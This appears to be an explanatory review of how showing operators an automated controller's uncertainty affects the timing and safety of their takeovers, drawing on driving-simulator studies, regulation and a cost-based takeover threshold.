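# Showing Operators How Uncertain an Automated Controller Is, and Whether It Helps Them Step In on Time

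## What does it mean to show a controller's uncertainty, and what is a well-timed intervention?

Automated controllers drive cars, run chemical plants and help to balance power grids. They are usually supervised, which means that they act by themselves but a person can overrule them. Most supervised controllers work well in some conditions and badly in others, and the operator often cannot foresee the change. An uncertainty display is any signal that shows an operator how likely the controller is to cope with the current situation. Some designers call it a confidence, reliability or capability display.

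Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, put 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph while they searched for letters on a tablet. The drive passed through fog of varying thickness. At its thickest, visibility was about 91 metres, which a car at that speed covers in under three seconds. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the automation failed and an alarm told the driver to take control. A stationary vehicle stood in the lane seven seconds ahead, and another was overtaking on the right at 89 mph. One group of drivers had only the alarm and the view through the windscreen. The other also had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened.

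The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a similar problem on real roads. It is assessing whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can detect that poor visibility has degraded its view of the road and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (Tesla North, 2026) reported that NHTSA upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026 and that it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

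### Where the uncertainty comes from

Kunze traces uncertainty from sensor to action. The data can be uncertain because a sensor is blocked, noisy or late, or because fog droplets scatter the pulses that some sensors send out. Software adds more uncertainty when it merges and simplifies the readings, and motors and brakes add a little more when they carry out a command imprecisely. Statisticians divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that nobody can remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or data. Fog can cause both, since it adds noise to each reading and the developers may have collected little driving data in fog.

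A controller can also go wrong because its model is imperfect. For example, it may use a simplified model of how a car brakes on a wet road, which can fail even in familiar weather. Learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written rules, can also encounter out-of-distribution states, which are operating conditions unlike those they were trained on. Their output in these states may look as definite as it does anywhere else.

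One of two common ways to estimate a learned controller's uncertainty is to train several models on the same task from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Suppose five models estimate the distance to the car ahead. In clear air they give 60, 61, 59, 60 and 60 metres, a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres. In fog they give 35, 80, 52, 61 and 47 metres, and the standard deviation rises to about 15 metres. This method can miss errors because models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

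The other way is to score how unusual the input is. Software reduces each camera image to a list of numbers, x, and measures how far that list is from the average of the training images, μ, allowing for how much those images vary. One standard score is d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images, a table of how their numbers vary together. A high score means the image is unfamiliar, but not necessarily that it shows something dangerous, since a bright pink lorry is unusual and most likely harmless.

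To turn either number into a probability that the car will handle the situation, engineers have to compare the scores with a record of past successes and failures. If they do this well, the result is calibrated confidence, which matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated display shows 80 percent, the car handles the situation about 80 percent of the time. A later section covers displays that are poorly calibrated.

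### Forms of display

A continuous gauge, such as Kunze's heartbeat, shows the estimate all the time and leaves the judgement to the operator. It can show one figure for the whole car or separate figures for functions such as steering and distance keeping. Separate figures help the operator find the likely fault but give them more to read.

Graded warnings divide the same uncertainty estimate into a few levels. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tested some on 215 people who watched videos projected in front of the windscreen while a simulated car drove. One version left the video playing and showed bars beside it that grew and turned from green through yellow to red as a handover became more likely. A second instead replaced the picture with a "check environment" message when uncertainty was high, while the sound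 kept playing. A third combined the bars and the message.

In control rooms, the usual signal is an alarm. A binary alarm has two states, normal and alert, while a likelihood alarm has three or more stages that show how probable a real problem is. With a likelihood alarm, weak evidence of a leak produces a different sound from near-certain evidence.

A takeover request is a signal for the driver or operator to take control now. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most of the car industry uses, calls it a request to intervene. The request gives the least information about uncertainty, because the driver learns only that the estimate has crossed a threshold. In Kunze's experiment, the automation switched off as soon as the alarm sounded, whereas other systems keep driving for some seconds while the person gets ready.

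A controller that requests human confirmation proposes an action, such as disconnecting an overloaded power line, and waits for a person to approve it before acting. The designer has to decide what the controller does if nobody answers. Waiting may be safe in a plant where a tank takes an hour to fill, but not in a car that will reach a stationary vehicle in seven seconds.

A warning's colour and sound matter as well as its content. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the site Electrek, reports that the American investigation also covers Tesla's 2024 change to its warning of degraded vision. The warning went from red to yellow and lost its sound. Even if the message is the same, a driver is more likely to miss the new version.

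### Who has to watch the road

How much a display has to do depends on what the person is supposed to be doing while the controller is running. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for cars, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, puts it, "be prepared to take control at any time". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

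At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set limits of road, speed and weather. This level is awkward because the person has no duty to monitor the system but must remain available to take over on request. Gerber and colleagues point out that this assumes the system can diagnose its own limits. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must reach safety without human help, so a display matters much less.

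UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads. It originally capped speed at 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes in an emergency. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, notes that the regulation does not itself forbid use at night or in rain. Each manufacturer states the conditions its system can handle. Outside those conditions, the system must ask the driver to take over, bring the car to a safe state itself, or both. Such cars are still on their way to some large markets. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reported that Volkswagen had started testing in Hefei.

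Drivers sometimes take control without being asked. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They also took control 43 times without a request, which a study of only responses to requests would have missed. Many of these takeovers happened because some of the experimenters let large gaps open up ahead, and the assessors were experts who had been told to monitor the system. Ordinary drivers absorbed in a film would probably take control unprompted less often.

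### Timing and safety margin

Time to takeover is the time from a takeover request to the operator's first control input. Kunze counted any steering wheel turn of at least three degrees, or any use of the brake or accelerator, as an input. This time is easy to measure, but it is fairly easy to misinterpret because a startled driver can jerk the wheel in half a second without having looked in the mirror.

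Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment after which intervention is too late, so it is shorter than the time to impact. Suppose a takeover request comes when a car travelling at 70 mph is seven seconds, or about 219 metres, from an obstacle. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes about 61 metres, which the car would cover in two seconds at 70 mph. A driver who means to brake therefore has about five seconds of lead time. On a wet road, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the lead time is just under four seconds. An uncertainty display could lengthen it, because the display may start to change long before the takeover request.

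Time to collision is the time left before impact if speeds and paths stay the same, calculated by dividing the gap to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing. Minimum time to collision is the smallest value during an event and measures safety margin. When drivers in the fog experiment avoided a collision by changing lanes, Kunze used the value at the start of the lane change.

The two measures can give different results, as they did in that experiment. Drivers with the heartbeat display kept an average minimum of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. They took over in 2.1 seconds rather than 2.4, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. The result is enough to show that reaction time cannot stand in for safety, though the evidence is limited because each driver faced only one failure, on a single foggy route.

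The link between the two is probably situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Kunze designed the emergency to require all three. A driver had to notice both the stationary vehicle and the overtaking one, understand that the next lane was not free yet, and predict when it would be. A driver who already knew this when the alarm sounded could act well without acting any faster. The next section discusses how a display might give drivers this awareness.

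### Whether stepping in was right

Both measures leave out whether the person should have stepped in. An intervention is unnecessary if the automation would have handled the situation without it. An intervention is missed if the automation would have failed and the person either did not step in or did so after the lead time had run out.

In an invented example, two displays, A and B, are each tried on 100 drives into fog. In each set, the automation is going to fail on 10 drives, and the car issues a takeover request with five seconds of lead time. The automation would cope on the other 90.

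| | Intervention necessary (10 drives) | Intervention not necessary (90 drives) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver steps in | Correct intervention: A 9, B 7 | Unnecessary intervention: A 5, B 30 |
| Driver does not step in, or is too late | Missed intervention: A 1, B 3 | Correct restraint: A 85, B 60 |

Suppose seven of the nine correct interventions with display A came after 1.9 seconds on average, and the other two after 4 seconds each. The average is then about 2.4 seconds. With display B, the two slow drivers never reacted in time. An average reaction time covers only the people who reacted, so the average over the remaining seven is 1.9 seconds. Display B looks about half a second faster, even though it has three times as many missed interventions and six times as many unnecessary ones.

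Filling in such a table requires knowing what the automation would have done if left alone. In a simulator, the experimenter decides that in advance. On a real road, nobody can be sure, and people may disagree about whether an intervention was necessary. Some of the Dutch assessors, for example, took over to keep traffic flowing, which prevents no crash but may be good driving. An unnecessary intervention can also be dangerous, since a sudden manual swerve in fog can cause the accident that the automation would have avoided. A well-timed intervention is one that the situation required and that began early enough to leave some margin.

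Over weeks of use, false alerts can change how people respond to real ones. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that indicate a real problem. If a fog warning sounds twenty times and five of those are real, it is 25 percent. After many false alerts, people may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This reduces compliance, which means acting when the system signals a problem, and can lead an operator to ignore a true alarm. Reliance means not acting or checking when the system signals nothing. An operator who relies too much on the system can miss a failure that sets off no alarm.

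Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. It differs from calibrated confidence, which is a property of the machine's estimate and, even when perfect, doesn't help a driver who has stopped looking at the gauge that shows it.

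## How could a confidence display make an operator act sooner, or later?

The usual argument for uncertainty displays starts from trust. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) set out the steps in *Automation Transparency*, the journal article on the fog experiment. The display changes how much the driver trusts the automation at that moment. A driver who trusts it less looks at the road more, which builds situation awareness. When the automation fails, a driver who already knows where the other vehicles are has less to work out and takes the correct action sooner.

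### The links in the chain

A display may raise or lower the trust that people learn from using a system, but a single drive is unlikely to change how readily they trust machines in general. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two driving experiments, one in which a simple human-like symbol raised trust and one in which abstract bars lowered it. Neither result refutes the chain, which requires trust to fall only when the automation is in difficulty, because an average over a whole drive can hide when trust fell.

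Trust should affect where drivers look, because every glance at the road takes time from something else. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which drivers directed 41 percent of their gaze at the road when the car drove itself and 75 percent when they drove. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency, roughly too little checking of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. If so, a display should help a busy operator more than one with nothing else to do. In the fog experiment, drivers who trusted the car more also checked the road and instruments less often, but the cause could run in either direction, since a driver who looks out often may see more reasons to doubt the car.

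A driver can look without becoming aware of the situation. A half-second glance at the road may show a vehicle ahead but not that it is stationary, and a glance at a gauge shows that the automation is having difficulty but not what is in the next lane. A driver who is aware of the situation may take over before any request, or may respond to a request no faster but with a better manoeuvre.

Trust may not explain how a confidence display affects when operators act. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 people a simulated chemical plant with an alarm. Depending on the group, between 10 and 90 percent of its alerts were real. People's estimates of the alerts' reliability predicted how often they responded, and their trust ratings did not explain that link. Trust was lowest in the group whose alerts were right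 half the time and somewhat higher in the group whose alerts were nearly always false. The ratings seem to have measured how predictable the alarm was. The result suggests that a display might work simply by showing people the odds, but it may not apply to a driver who can look through the windscreen, because these participants could not check an alert against other data.

### Directed and captured attention

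Psychologists call attention endogenous when people direct it according to their goals and knowledge, as when a driver checks a gauge every ten seconds. They call it exogenous when something conspicuous captures it, as when a driver looks up because the dashboard flashed.

A silent gauge helps only if the driver looks at it. It is supposed to correct excessive trust, but a driver who trusts the car too much has little reason to look. Even a driver with well-placed trust can miss a failure, because a very reliable system needs only occasional checks and a failure can easily occur between them. Kunze and colleagues therefore made the screen of their heartbeat display turn red for half a second whenever the rate rose, to capture the driver's attention.

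A display that captures attention reaches operators whatever they think of the system. But it interrupts their work each time, and if most of the interruptions turn out to be pointless, operators may start to respond late or not at all (the cry-wolf effect).

### What makes trust appropriate

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, so designers should aim for appropriate trust, not just more trust. They described three properties of trust: calibration, resolution and specificity. When calibration is poor, people trust a system too much and misuse it, or trust a useful system too little and leave it switched off. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function, such as steering, or to a particular moment.

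Suppose a car can handle 99 percent of clear stretches of road and 60 percent of foggy ones, and one stretch in ten is foggy. Overall, it can handle about 95 percent. A driver who trusts it 95 percent everywhere is right on average, but their trust has no resolution, so they will be far too relaxed in fog. A second driver knows the car does worse in fog but doesn't notice the fog thickening, so their trust lacks temporal specificity. A third driver sees the fog but lacks functional specificity, because they stop trusting the steering even though the fog affects only the distance sensor.

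A single gauge for the whole car could help the first two drivers but not the third. A two-state warning would help the first driver less than a gauge would, because it cannot distinguish mild from severe difficulty. With any of these displays, someone still has to decide how much doubt should lead a person to act.

### When to step in

Let p be the probability that the automation will fail in the present situation if nobody intervenes. An unnecessary intervention costs F, a missed one costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. Stepping in has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, since it is a mistake only if the automation would have coped. Staying out has an expected cost of pM. Stepping in is the cheaper choice when

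pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 0.1. The operator should therefore step in when a calibrated display shows 89 percent confidence, even though the automation would probably have succeeded. Right at the threshold, nine interventions in ten are unnecessary, so a high rate of unnecessary interventions does not by itself show that operators judge badly.

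In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the same kind of threshold for software that sorts cases into classes. In his example, a card company reasonably refuses a large transaction that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines, which is an easy mistake here because taking over requires effort even when it is necessary. F should be the extra cost of stepping in rather than staying out when the automation would cope, and M should be the extra cost of staying out rather than stepping in when it would fail.

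F also depends on what the operator was doing. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models handovers as having a switching cost. In this model, if the human's switching cost is much larger than the machine's, an override is worthwhile only when the human is already highly engaged. A driver absorbed in a film has a higher F than one watching the traffic, and so has a reason to wait longer.

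Engineers who set an alarm face the same trade-off. They usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that this threshold is not the best one for machine and human together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the human monitors. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing the misses and false alarms of human and machine, weighting each error by how serious it is and by how often failures occur.

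### Waiting for better evidence

An operator can also wait before deciding whether to step in, an option the threshold leaves out. Waiting brings better evidence but uses up lead time. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off with Protos, an emergency medicine program that calculated how long to keep analyzing a case before recommending a treatment. For a severe breathing problem, it stopped after 20 seconds. When they changed its settings to make delay less dangerous, it stopped after 40 seconds.

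The probability of failure at which an operator should intervene rises as the intervention becomes less likely to work. The operator should intervene when p > F/(F + sM), where p is the probability that the controller is failing, F is the harm from an unnecessary intervention, M is the harm from a failure that an intervention could have prevented, and s is the chance that an intervention would still work. With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 0.1 when an intervention is certain to work and about 0.18 when it has an even chance.

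All numbers in this example are invented. A car enters fog with five seconds of lead time, and its display shows a 4 percent probability of failure. Each second, that probability is equally likely to nearly double or to drop to 1 percent and stay there. The table shows a drive on which it keeps rising. "Waiting" means waiting one second and then taking whichever action has the lowest expected loss.

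| Seconds elapsed | Lead time left (seconds) | Probability of failure | Chance that stepping in works | Expected cost of stepping in now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 7% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 95% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 49% | 50% | 2.72 | 4.41 |

The probability that the driver needs to step in passes 0.1 at two seconds. Stepping in then has an expected loss of about 0.93, which is 0.87 × 1 for the chance that it is unnecessary plus 0.13 × 0.05 × 9 for the chance that it is necessary but fails. Waiting another second has a lower expected loss, about 0.65. Half the time the probability drops to 0.01, and leaving the car alone has an expected loss of only 0.09. The other half of the time the driver steps in a second later, with an expected loss of 1.20. At three seconds,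 stepping in becomes the better choice, because waiting another second would reduce the remaining chance of success too much.

So an accurate display can give a sensible driver a reason to act later. A driver who knew at two seconds that the probability was 13 percent, and expected to learn nothing more, should step in at once. With the display, the same driver should wait one more second. If the stakes were higher, with M at 49, the best moment to step in would be at two seconds. For a driver who takes two seconds to register each new figure, stepping in is never worthwhile on this drive, because by the time the driver registers a figure high enough to justify acting, the action is too unlikely to work.

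Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, analysed a more general choice between an option of known value and one whose value can be learned only through noisy readings. They found that waiting is most often worthwhile when the options are hard to tell apart and delay does little harm. Each extra reading is worth less than the one before. After j readings with a standard deviation of σ, the next can improve the expected reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j + 1)). If σ is 1, that is 0.28 after the first reading and 0.07 after the fifth. The formula assumes that all readings are equally noisy, but a car's sensors may give less noisy readings of an obstacle as it gets closer, so a driver could gain more from a late reading than the formula implies.

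Late evidence of failure can also be nearly worthless. *RESCUE* (2026) shows this for robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor detected 88 percent of failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate had been about 1 percent or less, but it was 7.25 percent.

Few drivers do these calculations while driving, but their choices can come close to the calculated best. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses of various takeover decisions, then tested other people in a driving simulator. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, they tended towards the choice with the highest expected gain, calculated from the ratings and the system's accuracy. With less time, they made simple, cautious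 choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision, whatever the system suggested. In the example above, the best moment to act comes with two seconds left. A driver could probably act at that moment only after deciding beforehand to brake if the figure was still rising.

### How a display could delay action

The most obvious risk is that people look at the display instead of the process it describes. Cai and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 people in a driving simulator, where a tablet rated the car's perception of its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. The drivers had no other task, but they still looked at the tablet for long periods while the car drove itself. In the fog experiment, about 12 percent of drivers' gaze before the takeover request went to the heartbeat display. Some of that gaze would otherwise have gone to the letter search and some to the road.

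An operator may also delay acting to wait for the gauge to move. The driver in the example had a good reason to wait, since the next reading might have made a takeover pointless. But a driver who can already see brake lights ahead and hesitates because the gauge is steady is relying on it too much. This over-reliance is more dangerous when there are more failures the gauge can't detect.

High confidence readings may make operators relax. With the costs used here, an operator should take over when the reading falls to 90 percent, even though that sounds like a good score. Some failures still occur at a reading of 99 percent, and the reassurance does more harm if the figure is wrong.

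Reading a display also takes time. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked on this problem with NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine seemed faulty during a burn, continuing could destroy it, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry defined the net value of showing an item as how much it improves the decision, minus the loss from the time spent reading it. Showing an item that would not change the decision only delays it. In the fog example, a driver who sees 25 percent at three seconds and spends another second confirming it raises the expected loss from 1.20 to 1.88. Horvitz and Barry's system, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. It listed possible faults with their probabilities only when the chance of a fault passed a small threshold.

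### What each account predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and some predict the same result. For example, the trust chain, captured attention and a deliberate weighing of the odds could each explain an increase in safety margin. The table lists findings that would help distinguish the mechanisms.

| Account | Expected finding | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
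| Trust guides attention | As uncertainty rises, trust falls and glances at the road increase before any takeover request | Safety margin improves with no change in trust or gaze |
| The display captures attention | A flash or sound helps even people with high trust, and helps less after many false alerts | A slow, silent change works equally well |
| Operators weigh odds and costs | People step in above a threshold that moves when the costs change, and trust ratings explain little | Behaviour stays the same whatever the costs |
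| The gauge takes attention from the process | Glances at the gauge replace glances at the road, and a sound or a display at the edge of vision works better | People with a gauge look at the road more than people without one |
| People wait for the gauge or relax | When the automation fails at a high confidence reading, people with a display act later than people without one | The two groups act equally fast |
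| The display adds workload | The benefit shrinks or reverses as other tasks get harder | The benefit is the same under light and heavy load |

Testing whether people wait or relax requires an experiment with failures while the display shows high confidence. The fog experiment could not test this because its only failure came when the heartbeat was fastest, which signaled low confidence.

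## Do uncertainty displays make drivers take over faster or more safely?

In driving simulators, drivers who can see how uncertain the automation is tend to keep a larger safety margin when it fails. The evidence that they also react faster is weaker. Few experiments have compared drivers with and without such a display, and most were small, so the details of what the drivers saw and had to do matter.

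### An uncertain face and seven bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) put people in a simulated car that did most of the driving while they worked on other tasks. Only some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also seemed to be more aware of the situation and to know more about how the automation could fail. Even so, they trusted the automation more than the other drivers did.

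The symbol was a simple face with an uncertain expression that appeared on the instrument panel in unclear situations, so it was closer to a two-state warning than to a gauge. Part of the analysis used quantile regression, which can estimate a difference among, for example, the tenth of drivers with the least time left, as well as in the middle of the range. This is useful because the drivers with the least time left are the most likely to crash, and an average can improve even if they do no better.

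Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) later reported the opposite when reviewing earlier work. They wrote in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* that minimum times to collision were "significantly lower" with the symbol, which would mean a smaller margin. This is almost certainly a slip, because the same passage describes the takeovers as safer, and Beller and colleagues clearly report an increase in their abstract.

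Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested an uncertainty display on 59 drivers in simulated snow. The display had seven bars on the instrument panel, each standing for one level of uncertainty. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars took control faster than drivers without them, even though they looked away from the road more and spent longer on other tasks.

That is surprising if a display works by making people watch the road, but when they look may matter more than how much. In a hypothetical ten-minute drive, nine minutes have light snow and one has heavy snow, and the automation fails during the heavy snow. A driver without a display looks at the road half the time throughout, or five minutes in total. A driver with a display looks at it 40 percent of the time in light snow and 90 percent in heavy snow, or four and a half minutes in total. The second driver looks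 at the road less overall but is nearly twice as likely to be looking at it when the automation fails. Helldin's drivers may have done something similar, but a total for the whole drive can't show it.

### What changed in the fog

The fog experiment is more detailed because Kunze and colleagues measured trust, gaze and awareness before the failure as well as the takeover itself. Their 34 drivers were 31 years old on average and had held a licence for 11 years. Before the main drive, they practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and the researchers told all of them that the automation could fail. The fog had four levels, with visibility of about 1,000 metres at the clearest, and the heartbeat display showed a matching rate of 50, 80, 110 or 140 beats a minute.

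Drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. Drivers without it gave similar trust ratings at every level of fog, although they could see the fog through the windscreen. Drivers with the display also solved fewer letter searches in thick fog than in clear air, while the others worked at much the same rate throughout.

The researchers used eye tracking to compare where drivers looked in the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, with where they looked in the 40 seconds before that, when the air was clear. In the group with the heartbeat, the share of gaze on the road rose by about 22 percentage points in the fog, and the share on the letter search fell by about the same amount. The share on the heartbeat rose by about 7 points. In the other group, the division of attention did not change significantly. In thick fog, the heartbeat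 therefore drew attention mostly from the tablet rather than from the road, which was the concern raised in the previous section.

To measure situation awareness directly, the researchers froze the simulation halfway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked drivers about their surroundings. The traffic at that moment matched the later emergency, but without the stationary vehicle. Drivers with the heartbeat did better on every question, and their overall advantage was statistically significant.

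The table gives the results after the takeover request. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | 0.032 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | 0.010 |
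| Time to takeover | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | Not significant |

At 70 mph, a car covers about 87 metres in 2.77 seconds and about 51 metres in 1.64 seconds. Drivers with the heartbeat also swerved less sharply, as shown by their lower sideways acceleration. Braking and acceleration along the road did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Where the extra second came from

The takeover request came seven seconds before impact. Assuming the car kept its speed, drivers with the heartbeat display had about 4.91 seconds left when they first used the controls, and drivers without it had about 4.64 seconds, a difference of 0.27 seconds. By the time they changed lanes, the display group had 1.12 seconds more left than the other group. About three quarters of this extra margin appeared after the first input, so time to takeover does not measure it. This calculation is rough because it compares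 group averages and because a driver who brakes uses up the remaining time more slowly.

Greater awareness would explain the pattern. A driver who still has to look for the overtaking car may touch the brake just as early as a driver who already knows about it, but will change lanes later and have to steer harder.

An alarm also makes it harder for a display to speed up the first input, because all drivers hear the alarm at the same moment. Kunze and colleagues suggested that the letter search kept both groups alert, so both reacted quickly. This might explain why they did not find the faster takeovers Helldin's team found.

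Experiments without uncertainty displays also show that takeovers with similar reaction times can differ in safety. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers each went through 18 simulated situations that differed in visibility, in the gap to the car ahead and in how that car changed speed. None of these factors significantly changed reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds, but the gap and the other car's behaviour did affect how long drivers took to control the situation after reacting. The risk of a small minimum time to collision depended on how long this took and on whether the driver chose a suitable response, such as braking when the car ahead slowed sharply.

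Drivers can take over more slowly and still perform better. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which drivers who had more time before the hazard took longer to take over but performed better. Drivers with more time can look around before they act. So if a display gives drivers more notice of trouble, researchers should not count it a failure if it doesn't shorten their reactions.

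Reaction times also vary so much that a small effect is hard to detect. Across 520 takeovers that Liang and colleagues discuss, the average time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported, the average was about 1.14 seconds. The difference of 0.27 seconds in the fog experiment is much smaller than this variation, much of which comes from differences in the drivers, their other tasks and the urgency of the situation.

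Some reviews still focus on reaction time. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback*, for example, pooled 19 studies of takeover requests that drivers can feel and compared response times. A similar analysis of uncertainty displays would miss the main benefit found in the fog experiment.

### What the display cost

Drivers with the heartbeat display had a larger margin, but they also reported significantly more effort on a standard workload questionnaire than drivers without it. The other ratings, such as mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly. In interviews, drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. The display does not seem to have made them anxious, since their own heart rates did not follow the one on the screen.

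Drivers with the heartbeat display also solved fewer letter searches than the others, even in the clearest air, when the display was calmest. The display is meant to draw drivers away from other work in thick fog, when they need to watch the road, but losing work in clear air has no such benefit. Drivers have to check a silent display regularly even when nothing is wrong, because they can only learn that it hasn't changed by looking at it.

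This drawback matters most at Level 3, where the car's main attraction is that the driver can do something else. In Helldin's experiment, by contrast, drivers who saw the seven bars spent longer on other tasks and still took over faster. It is unclear why the results differ. A row of bars may be easier to take in at a glance than an animated heartbeat with a number, but the tasks and the weather also differed. Designers have also tried to reduce the drawback with peripheral lights and seat vibrations, which the next section covers.

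### Warnings with a reason attached

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, used coloured lights to show uncertainty to 54 drivers in a simulated car. The lights turned from green to yellow to red as conditions worsened. They were steady for some drivers, and flashed or slowly brightened and dimmed for others. Some drivers also saw a short text when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". Each driver went through eight events, two of which ended in a takeover request with only three seconds' warning.

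The rhythm of the lights had no significant effect on any measure of the takeover. Drivers who read the text reacted faster and kept a longer minimum time to collision, and some of them took over before the request came. Every driver had the coloured lights, so this experiment cannot show whether the colours helped. It does suggest that drivers who already know the car is uncertain can still benefit from knowing why, because a message such as "dense fog" suggests what to look for, while a red light only tells them to be careful.

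The margin improved even though the text did not significantly change drivers' trust or the share of time they spent looking at the road. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that displays work by lowering trust and drawing drivers' eyes to the road. In the fog experiment, trust and gaze both changed along with the margin. Perhaps the red light had already drawn as much attention to the road as drivers could spare, and the text helped them understand what they saw. However, Huang and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, so they would have missed a brief fall in trust during the fog.

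Drivers who saw the text varied their position in the lane more. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign of less stable driving and suggested extra mental load as a cause. They may be right, but in the dense-fog event the driver had to steer around a stopped vehicle, which also increases the variation. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis apparently treated 84 takeovers from 54 people as independent. Two takeovers by the same driver are likely to be similar, so this would make the p-values too low. The result for lane position (p = 0.047) could easily lose its significance under a stricter analysis, while the results for reaction time and margin (both p = 0.007) are less likely to.

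More explanation does not always make drivers take over faster. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, an assistant in a simulated car gave some drivers fuller information about its actions than others, but the fuller information had almost no effect on how quickly they took over. Drivers took over in 1.54 seconds on average when the assistant's information was reliable and in 2.45 seconds when it was not.

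### When the car does not know that it is failing

All the displays so far depend on the car detecting that it is in difficulty. If its software misses a pedestrian entirely, that pedestrian won't lower its reported confidence or trigger a takeover request. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers on such silent failures. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. None of the displays showed confidence, but a driver could spot a failure by noticing that a pedestrian had no box or that the planned path ran straight into them.

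Each driver went through six failures, by day or by night, and drivers took over before the collision in about 85 percent of the failures analysed. The type of display had no significant overall effect on this rate. Drivers with the boxes did report greater awareness than those without a display, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and more aware drivers took over more often and earlier.

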